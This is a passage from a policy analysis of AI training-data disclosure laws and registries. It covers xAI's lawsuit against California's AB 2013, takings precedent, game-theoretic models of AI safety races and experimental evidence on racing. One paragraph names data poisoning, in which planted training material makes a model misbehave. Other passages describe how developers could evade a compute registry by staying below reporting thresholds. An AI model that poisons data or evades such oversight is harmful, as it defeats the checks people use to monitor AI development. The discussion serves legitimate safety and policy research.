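This reasoning applies only partly to a confidential registry that officials alone can read. Customers would never see the entries, so a government would have to justify the registry on other grounds, such as safety monitoring. But the order also distinguishes laws that make a company address the public from laws that make it report to the government, as a confidential registry would. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, laws that make a company address the public generally face the strictest review unless they cover commercial speech.

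OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own summaries by January 2026. Hattingh argues that if xAI could be as general as they were, it would be highly unusual for its summary to contain a trade secret. The posted summaries are good evidence that a developer can write one it is willing to publish. They are weaker evidence that full compliance does no commercial harm because, as LawAI noted, California had not yet said how much detail it wanted or tried to enforce the law. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had far less freedom if the law had required an exact token count.

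### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July 2026, two groups filed amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders to a case, in support of California.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed one brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compared the summary to an ingredient label and stressed that developers don't have to hand over their datasets, algorithms or source code. They said its users could include parents worried about what a chatbot was trained on and companies that could face legal liability for the AI products they buy. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech at Columbia University, filed the other brief. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its argument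 that large technology companies control what the public knows about AI systems, and that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about products.

Both briefs focus on free speech, so they do little to test xAI's claim about how rivals would use the information.

On November 18, 2026, the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's challenge to California's AI disclosure law. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug pricing and climate change. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Even a ruling for California might not settle whether xAI's datasets contain trade secrets, since the judges could just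 agree that xAI had not given enough detail.

### When the government has to pay for a secret

A US government can sometimes require a company to reveal a trade secret, but it may owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment if this counts as a taking of private property. xAI argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets in two ways.

First, xAI argued that publication would be an outright seizure, because an owner that can no longer exclude others from a secret has lost it. Hattingh knows of no company that has won this argument over trade secrets. Second, xAI argued that the law would interfere with its property so severely that it amounted to a taking. A court decides that claim by weighing the economic damage, the nature and public purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected the law to protect its investment.

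xAI says consumers have little use for the summaries, while Hattingh lists uses for researchers and journalists as well. Knowing where training data came from could help them assess the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the data to make a model misbehave. It could also help them judge whether a model had already seen the questions used to test it.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether companies could expect data they submitted to a government registry to stay confidential. Pesticide companies had to register their products with the Environmental Protection Agency and file health and safety data. In 1978, Congress changed the law to let the agency publish much of this data and use one company's data when deciding whether to register another company's product. Monsanto, a chemical company, sued.

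The Court first held that data protected as a trade secret under state law was property. Disclosing the data to others would destroy the owner's right to exclude them from it. xAI quotes the Court as calling that right "central to the very definition of the property interest". The Court then considered what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it filed each set of data, which depended on the law at the time.

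| When Monsanto filed | What the pesticide law told companies | Could disclosure be a taking? | Equivalent for an AI registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 changes | No explicit promise of confidentiality | No | The law doesn't say whether entries will stay secret |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 changes | The agency would keep trade secrets confidential | Yes | The law promises secrecy, but the government later publishes the entries |
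| After the 1978 changes | The agency could disclose and reuse the data under stated rules | No | The law says from the start that the government will publish the entries |

Monsanto could rely on the explicit promise made between 1972 and 1978. After that, it filed data knowing the rules, in return for permission to sell its products. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto couldn't stop the disclosure if it could claim compensation from the government afterwards.

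If the US government adopted the 2024 design, promised to keep the entries confidential and later published them, it might therefore owe developers compensation for any trade secrets in them. The amount would depend on what those secrets were still worth. An old compute figure would probably be worth less than a training method that rivals hadn't discovered.

xAI had no comparable promise from California. It relied on general trade-secret law when it started work in spring 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. Hattingh replies that US law has long balanced secrecy against the public's need for information, and that a company entering such a new industry should have expected regulation. He notes that California already requires disclosures about products including cleaning supplies, cookware and pesticides.

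The reasoning in *Monsanto* also suggests that xAI's argument about expectations may be strongest for its oldest models. xAI released Grok-1 before the bill existed, but released Grok-3 and Grok-4 after the governor had signed it in September 2024. The oldest models' details are probably worth least to competitors, unless they include a valuable dataset from 2023 that xAI still uses.

### Cigarette recipes

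A federal appeals court in Boston was more protective of company secrets in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then make the lists public. The court held that the law was an unconstitutional taking, even though companies had advance notice that the state could publish their lists.

In passages that xAI quotes, the judges described the economic damage as "potentially tremendous" because publication would make it much easier to reverse-engineer the secrets. They also held that a state must show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it completely destroys valuable trade secrets. After this decision, a government that wants to publish can rely less on *Monsanto*, because warning companies in advance may not be enough.

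How much the tobacco case would help an AI developer depends on what the developer must disclose. A detailed training procedure resembles a recipe because a rival could follow it, and an unusual data source could be like an ingredient that a rival might want to buy. A parameter count is much less like a recipe.

Both older cases arose because the government could disclose what companies had filed. xAI's complaint is also about publication, and xAI objects in its motion that AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark information as confidential. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest that California cites. Much of xAI's objection would not apply to a registry that withheld sensitive entries from the public, as long as those entries stayed confidential.

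### Know-how that leaves with employees

xAI has also accused a rival of taking its secrets. In a 2025 lawsuit, it claimed that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a deliberate scheme to obtain confidential information, Courthouse News reports. The alleged secrets included source code and xAI's operational advantages in launching data centres, which would tell a competitor much more than a list of model sizes.

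OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or even knew about the supposed secrets. OpenAI also said in its answer that the employees had a right under California law to change jobs.

By the end of June 2026, Judge Lin had dismissed xAI's trade-secret claims. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a blog post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, she found that xAI had not connected OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft by former xAI employees. The complaint's facts did not plausibly suggest that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal, and xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the material or built it into its products.

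The dismissal shows that hiring a competitor's staff is not enough to make a company liable for what they may have taken. It doesn't establish whether any employee took secrets or whether OpenAI benefited. Engineers also remember what they learned, including which experiments failed, and they can use their general skills in a new job. A company that regularly hires from a rival may therefore learn little more from that rival's registry entry.

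The case ended early, so the court never considered how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used its secrets, which Beck Reed Riden considers one of the hardest questions. A developer whose registry entry leaked would have the same problem. Suppose a rival read that the developer had used 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and then doubled its own planned training run to match. The rival could claim it had always intended to do so, and the finished model would contain no evidence to the contrary. Developers therefore have good reason to care more about preventing a leak than about their right to sue after one.

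## What formal models say about information and racing

The warning that rivals might take more risks after reading a developer's figures comes mainly from game theory. Judges in trade-secret cases consider what the developer would lose from disclosure, but none has had to decide whether a rival would then take more risks. In game theory, economists specify what each competitor wants and knows, then work out what each would do given what the others are doing. They can use such a model to find which conditions a dangerous race depends on, but not whether the AI industry meets them.

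### Safety as the price of speed

McKernon and colleagues based their warning partly on the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

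A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can add precautions until the two amounts are equal:

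s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

Any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake. If Δ is greater than e, the leader can choose complete safety, so the full rule is s = min(1, Δ/e).

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead halves to 0.15, the chance rises to 85%. With e = 0.5, the chances for the same two leads are 40% and 70%. These percentages follow from assuming that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, so they are not forecasts.

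In this model, copying increases the risk by shrinking Δ, the gap between the top two teams. If the second team learns a better training method and closes half the gap, the leader has to halve its safety to stay in front, even though its own system is no worse. Copying can also bring more teams within reach of the lead. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and all teams can see each other's positions, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

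Learning a rival's capability can change the risk of disaster even when nobody copies anything. With two teams, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e) in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1, where c is its capability and e is its enmity towards the other team. A leader with a capability of 1 and an enmity of 1 would therefore choose 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams then learn each other's capability and the rival's is 0.7, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the rival's is 0.2, the leader raises its safety to 0.8 and the chance falls to 20%.

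Whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous on average depends on how likely each of these cases is and how much disclosure changes the danger in each. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams.

| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
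| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the middle row, disclosure makes no difference on average. A leader with a capability of 0.8 has an average lead of 0.4, which is also the safety level it would choose without knowing its rival's capability.

In the top row, disclosure does harm because it can lead the strongest leaders to cut safety. A team with a capability of 2 would take full precautions if it couldn't see its rival. If it learns that the rival is 0.3 behind, it cuts its safety to 0.3. If it learns that the rival is 1.5 behind, it changes nothing, because it is already taking full precautions. In the bottom row, the second team is less concerned about losing and has less reason to take risks, so the leader can be twice as safe for any lead it can see.

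Teams that don't know even their own capability take the fewest risks. In the top row, a team that gives up 0.01 of safety raises its chance of finishing first by half a percentage point. But because it already wins half the time, its chance of causing a disaster also rises by half a point, so the cut leaves it no better off.

### How much luck decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete to develop a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of winning is:

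P(state 1 wins) = exp(mk<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(mk<sub>1</sub>) + exp(mk<sub>2</sub>)]

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. The larger m is, the closer even a tiny advantage in performance comes to guaranteeing victory.

If two equally capable states both take full precautions and each considers losing as bad as a disaster, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one cuts its safety to 0.9 when m is 1, its chance of finishing first rises to 52.5%, but its chance of winning safely falls to 47%. If m is 6, the same cut gives it a 65% chance of finishing first and a 58% chance of winning safely, so it has good reason to cut safety.

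Under this formula, two such states take full precautions when m is 2 or less. Above that, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, so the chance of disaster is 50% at m = 4 and 90% at m = 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite and equal rivals take no precautions.

Disclosure can raise or lower risk, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is safer on average than keeping them private, unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety, but only slightly if luck may still decide the race. Without disclosure, a weak state takes large risks because it suspects that it is behind. With the paper's illustrative values, disclosure becomes more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6. At that level, a state whose performance is 0.3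 ahead wins 86% of the time.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology is dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own caution and takes less care. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 1, making the two equally responsible for safety can halve the precautions both take. This version of the model describes AI better than a race with a single finisher, since several developers release powerful systems. Dropping the assumption raises the danger whatever the states know about each other, so it doesn't settle whether they should know more.

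The decisiveness of the AI race matters more for a registry, and the evidence on it is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell what extra effort would achieve. AI developers can predict fairly well how much more compute will lower a model's loss, which suggests a decisive race. But the leading companies' models were almost level in early 2026, and customers can switch when a better model appears, so a small lead doesn't win the market for good. Developers might still act as if it did if they believe the first company to automate AI research will pull away permanently.

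In their plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies published results about their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to the earlier model's prediction. That observation dates from a period when companies disclosed more than they do now, and nobody knows how much those companies would have invested in safety without competition. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own. Race position did affect unsafe choices in the experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

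### When it helps to share with a laggard

In both models, a wide gap is the safe situation, but a model in which the race unfolds over time can give the opposite result. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe one such model, by Stafford and co-authors, in which a wider gap lowers the risk if enmity is low and raises it if enmity is high. When enmity is high, a leak that helped the laggard catch up could make the race safer.

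Stafford and Trager have also studied deliberate knowledge sharing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite their work to support agreements that would identify countries with little chance of winning and give them technology or other benefits to keep them out of the race. They see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a similar agreement, in which most countries forgo weapons and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology.

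Under such a bargain, the leader gives up some know-how in exchange for restraint from its rival. An accidental leak doesn't secure that restraint, because the rival gets the know-how without promising anything in return. The leader would also need to know who is far behind. A company that expected to receive technology if it looked weak would have a reason to understate what it had, so both sides would need verified figures.

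### Seeing a rival slow down

Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements between teams harder. In their model, each team chooses a safety level only once, so it cannot slow down, see whether the others follow and then respond. Developers say they would like to do this in practice. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, indicated in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too.

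Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that develop their technologies at the same speed until each stops for good. While the more advanced firm continues, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. At first, the profits from further development outweigh the risk. Past a certain point, each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

If the firms can see each other perfectly, they always stop by that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice at once and then have no reason to continue alone. If the rival takes time to notice, the firm that stops first loses business while the rival keeps improving, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens, even though both would have preferred to stop.

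In the paper's simplest example, the longest average delay that rules out an endless race is:

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

Here λ is the rate at which disasters occur during the race, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values of λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the limit is 15 years if these are rates per year, and even a very slow registry would be fast enough.

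But a disaster rate (λ) of 1 per year means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and the model assumes that both firms know this. Lowering λ to 0.6, which means a 45% chance within a year, cuts the limit to seven years. The formula also shows only when an endless race becomes impossible. The firms may still go too far before they stop, though they go less far if news reaches them faster.

More transparency can also backfire when firms don't trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. With the same values, the firms could still agree to stop together if it took more than about 2.3 years on average to learn whether a rival had stopped. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, news arrives soon enough that each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If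 the delay is under seven months, stopping first is worth the risk because the rival will find out soon enough to follow. Under these conditions, a registry would do harm if it shortened the delay from three years to one, but would help if it shortened it to three months.

### Progress hidden inside the company

A developer can also train a powerful model and keep it to itself for months. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine how this affects whether firms hold back. In their formal model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading technology gets ahead of safety research. The firms avoid disaster by *pacing*, or developing no faster than safety research advances.

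Each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag, L, when the technology reaches the market. A firm that breaks the agreement and develops at top speed can therefore build up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival may then start racing too, but the firm that cheated keeps its head start, so a longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. In a hypothetical industry, a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 65% and lowers its rival's by 36%. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Suppose the disaster rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. The paper's formulas then give these limits:

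| Disaster rate per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2% | None, even with no lag |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | Nearly 4 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

At 2%, the firms prefer racing even if they can see everything, so disclosure can't help. At 25%, a firm would keep to the safe pace even if its rival didn't, so disclosure isn't needed. Disclosure matters in between, where it makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium whatever the lag.

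Early registration therefore has a benefit to weigh against its commercial cost. An early entry could have given seven months' notice of GPT-4, and in this model that notice would make it harder for any firm to build up a secret lead. Seven months of hidden progress would be too long at a disaster rate of 3% but acceptable at 5%.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal progress before release. A registry could do the same only if rivals received some of the information. The confidential 2024 design protects developers from copying, but rivals would receive none of the information, so developers could not use the registry to reassure one another and would have no new reason to slow down.

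Both papers assume that the firms agree on the size of the danger and expect to share fully in the loss. In the hypothetical industry above, a developer that estimates the disaster rate at 2% when its rival estimates 10% would keep racing, no matter how much it could see of its rival's work. Disagreement about the danger may therefore be a greater obstacle to pacing than secrecy is.

### Publishing every finding

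In the models discussed so far, disclosure shows firms where their rivals stand. Bostrom's paper on openness considers this kind of openness, about capabilities, separately from openness about science, code and data. Openness about capabilities works mainly through the information channel, and openness about science, code or data mainly through the diffusion channel.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the publication of research itself. Three developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. When they race, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

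The three developers go faster without the rule for two reasons. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Each developer also considers only its own share of the losses from the danger it adds, and the other two bear the rest.

If all three developers published every finding immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. They would all be working from the same technology, so none could get ahead or gain from being faster. Extra research by one developer would also bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so that developer would face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole.

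Armstrong and colleagues found that helping a rival catch up makes a race more dangerous, while in this model complete sharing makes it safer. The results are compatible because a developer that copies part of the leader's method narrows the gap but still has a prize to compete for, whereas if everyone has everything at once, there is no lead to win. A registry entry that named one architectural innovation would be far closer to partial copying than to complete sharing.

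Gan lists several ways real publication falls short of this ideal. Developers release findings late, which gives them a head start, and they keep some research private. Foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The result also requires all the developers to arrive at the same time, even if their computing power differs greatly.

The figures are illustrative too. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce a race of that speed. Gan distinguishes publishing findings from monitoring how much compute developers use for safety, which would make no findings public. Most of what a registry records would affect the contest as little as that monitoring would.

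### What rivals learn from inputs

The fear that registries will cause a race relies mostly on formal models in which rivals learn one another's capabilities, whereas a registry would mainly record what went into an AI model. Armstrong and colleagues noted this difference in 2013, observing that research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. The groups were therefore "effectively ignorant" of their own capability, which was the safest situation in the paper's formal model.

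Anyone can test a model once it is on the market, so the leading companies already know that their released models are close in capability. If that knowledge makes them less careful, much of the harm has already happened. A registry would add information about unreleased models and about how much effort rivals are making.

Research on scaling laws shows that compute is a good guide to capability when a single developer trains several models with the same methods and data. It is much less reliable for comparing developers. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4, and Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, each with far less compute. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three to 60 each year, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having 1.7 to 7.7 times as much compute. A developer that learned its rival had used twice as much compute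 therefore couldn't tell which of them was ahead. Total parameter counts are even less reliable when some of the models use mixture-of-experts designs. The comparisons rest on uncertain estimates for a few models, so they show that compute can mislead rivals but not how often it would.

A misleading figure can be worse than none. Suppose the two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model again have an enmity of 1, with the leader's capability at 1 and the rival's at 0.7. If an inflated compute figure makes the rival's capability look like 0.9, the leader sets its safety at 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%, compared with 70% if the information were accurate. If the figure makes the rival's capability look like 0.4, the leader sets its safety at 0.6. The rival can then win by setting its own safety just below 0.3, which leaves the chance of disaster at about 70%. A registry that published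 compute with no information about efficiency would make both errors more likely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model fits a registry better because it derives capability from a state's resources, such as its GDP and military spending. For a company, the equivalent would be its chips and its budget. Decisiveness measures how reliably those resources turn into victory. If compute is a poor predictor of which developer will have the best AI model, decisiveness is low, and disclosure makes the race safer in their model. A developer that learns its rival has similar resources has little reason to cut safety if neither can be confident of what those resources will produce.

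Compute is also more useful for checking whether a rival is keeping to an agreed pace. A developer needs to know what the rival is doing now, and a large training run is strong evidence that it hasn't slowed down.

| What rivals learn in a model | Closest information in a registry | How well it would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's capability | Size, compute and token count | Poorly across developers, better within one |
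| Each other's resources | Training compute and total speed of the clusters | Well |
| That a rival has stopped | No new entries | Poorly, because an unreleased model may have no entry |
| A rival's progress before release | An entry filed when training ends | Fairly well, but hardly at all if developers file just before release |
| Every research finding | Notable architectural innovations | Very poorly |

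Even if the registry reported compute promptly, developers could still cheat. A developer could stay within an agreed compute limit but move faster by improving its methods, and much faster if the higher estimates of algorithmic progress are right. It could also run many smaller experiments, each below the registration threshold. Rivals relying on the registry would think the developer was keeping its promise until it released the result.

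## How people, firms and states react to a rival's progress

The formal models assume that competitors work out their best move and make it. People in experiments often don't, and companies and governments act on politics, habit and old plans as well as on figures. Nobody has tested how competitors respond to a registry entry, but there is evidence on how they act when they can and can't see a rival's progress.

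### A race for £2

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran an imaginary technology company against one rival. Each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a £2 bonus, on top of a £2 fee and a few pence per round.

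A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Players chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would matter, but neither prediction held. They then searched the data for other patterns and found the result given in the paper's title.

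The finding is fragile. The table is based on estimates from the fullest regression and on the assumption that a player level with the rival is equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe.

| What the players chose in the last round | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% |
| Both Unsafe | 45% |

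Being behind is clearly associated with more risk only in the top row, and even that result is statistically significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The other three rows combine several estimates and could easily be noise.

A rival's last choice seemed to matter more. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the same player's chance of choosing Unsafe rose from 50% to about 65%. But some pairs took more risks than others throughout, which can make two reckless players look as if they are reacting to each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed each pair its own baseline, the estimate fell to about 57% and was no longer clearly distinguishable from no effect.

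Players always saw their rival's choices, earnings, risk and position, so the experiment can't show whether they would have taken more care without that information. Only winners could suffer a setback, so players who were losing had little to lose by being reckless. A lagging AI developer that skips its safety tests can still harm its customers and people who have never used its products. A company's board also has more at stake than the £2 in the experiment, and it has to consider lawyers, regulators and the company's reputation.

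Players who saw their rival's choice could also respond to caution by being cautious themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, two firms can slow down together only if this kind of exchange is possible.

### Hiding the score

Two other experiments did vary what competitors knew about each other. In *Procuring New Ideas* (Bossard, Möller and Roux, 2026), pairs of players in a Hamburg laboratory competed to produce the better idea, represented by a random score from 1 to 10. Each player paid a small fee for one score, then decided whether to pay 10 units for a second. The player with the best score won a prize of 20, 40 or 100 units. Before deciding whether to buy a second score, one group learned nothing about the rival, another learned who was ahead, and a third saw the rival's exact score.

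In theory, the effect of seeing a rival's score depends on the size of the prize. With a prize of 100, the paper's formulas imply that each player buys a second score 65% of the time when the rival's score is hidden and 56% when it is visible. The rate is lower when scores are visible because leaders with a good score can relax and followers facing a very high one give up. With a prize of 20, players who can't see the rival's score never buy, but 12.5% of those who can see it do, because some followers learn that the leader is easy to beat.

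The players broadly followed this pattern, except that followers bought a second score more often than predicted when they could see that the gap was small, and leaders responded by buying more often too. Neither did so when told only who was ahead. A small gap did not improve a follower's chances, because the second score did not depend on the first. A player on 2 and a player on 7 had the same chance of beating a rival on 8. Leading AI developers are nearly level, and if they behave like these players, publishing exact figures would make them compete harder than publishing only a ranking.

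In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) let players keep paying to search for higher scores over a longer contest, with or without a public leaderboard. Players who were behind searched more than leaders, and everyone searched less as the top score rose. The results largely supported the prediction that a leaderboard would reduce both total effort and the quality of the winning idea in a contest of that length. Some players who were behind may also have kept searching because of what they had already spent. In four-player contests, players who had let past spending sway them in a separate task kept paying for longer when they were behind.

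Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests the opposite. Lemus and Marshall, cited by Bossard and colleagues, estimate that Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, would receive 21% fewer entries without its public leaderboards. Prizes on such sites are usually small relative to the work involved, and the theory predicts that information encourages people under those conditions. The prize in frontier AI may be enormous, in which case the same theory predicts that disclosure should make rivals compete less hard. But the AI race has no fixed closing date, and Hudja and colleagues find that in a long enough contest a leaderboard should produce better results than secrecy. It is unclear whether the size of the prize or the length of the contest matters more.

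Players in these two experiments could change how much they spent but could not cut precautions. The results therefore bear on whether visible figures would speed up research, but not on whether they would make it more dangerous.

### When the follower gives up

In patent-race experiments, where progress builds up from round to round, players tend to change their effort when they fall behind. In Kassab and Xie's (2025) *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, pairs of players chose no, low or high effort in each round until one reached a target. Each could see the other's progress. Players made the most effort when they were level, less when they were ahead and the least when they were behind.

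Kassab and Xie's game also let know-how spread between players. When both players made an effort in the same round, each gained an extra point from the other's work, and players who had just gained this way invested more in the next round. This is mildly reassuring about whether copying discourages investment, but players could benefit from a rival's research only if they were doing some of their own.

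Not every experiment finds that followers are discouraged. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known economic model of patent races and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and a widening gap did not leave only one player investing. Tied players did invest more as they neared the finish, but this may only have reflected a general tendency to spend more later in the race.

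These followers may differ from those in the £2 race because a follower in a patent race has to pay for extra effort and gets nothing back if it loses, whereas a losing player in the £2 race could take risks without paying anything. An AI developer that learned it was far behind might therefore stop buying chips but still release its models with less testing. This is a guess based on two kinds of game, and nobody has run an experiment in which players could choose both how much to spend and how much risk to take.

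### War games

Real developers can also spy, lie and ask their governments for help. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. The sessions ran from 2020 to 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total.

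Secrecy didn't last long in these games. Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common events, and several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams that agreed to slow down struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Governments tended to be dealing with the previous generation of technology while companies worked on the next.

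These accounts suggest that reliable figures could help catch a team that is cheating on an agreement and stop governments from falling behind. They also suggest that a state determined to get a rival's training method would rather steal the model itself than read about it in a registry.

However, the findings are the recollections of the game's three senior facilitators. The game puts players in a race from the start, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Nobody ran a second set of games with better information to see whether the players behaved differently. The games can reveal moves that a formal model leaves out, but not how often real governments or companies would make them.

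### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The clearest case of a published training figure with visible consequences comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which came to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. It warned that this left out its earlier research and experiments. Meta had reported about 31 million chip-hours, on a faster chip, for Llama 3.1-405B.

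Outsiders could check that the number was plausible. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which is an ordinary speed.

The figure had no visible effect on share prices for a month. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Anyone could download its weights or use it free in an app, and DeepSeek charged businesses $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1. A week later the app topped Apple's US download chart, and on January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's market value by about $590 billion.

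This timing suggests that the training figure alone did not move the market, since investors reacted only once there was a popular, cheap and capable product to go with it. But the figure probably made the reaction stronger. A low price might only mean that a company is selling at a loss, and the $5.6 million figure gave people a reason to think that DeepSeek's costs were low too. Many people mistakenly repeated it as the cost of R1.

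Competitors' responses are closer to the warning about race dynamics. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive for its price and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, although Altman had said before R1 appeared that it was a couple of weeks away. This shows that a leading developer was willing to say it would speed up in response to a rival. It doesn't show that OpenAI cut any safety testing, and Altman was responding to a product that everyone could use.

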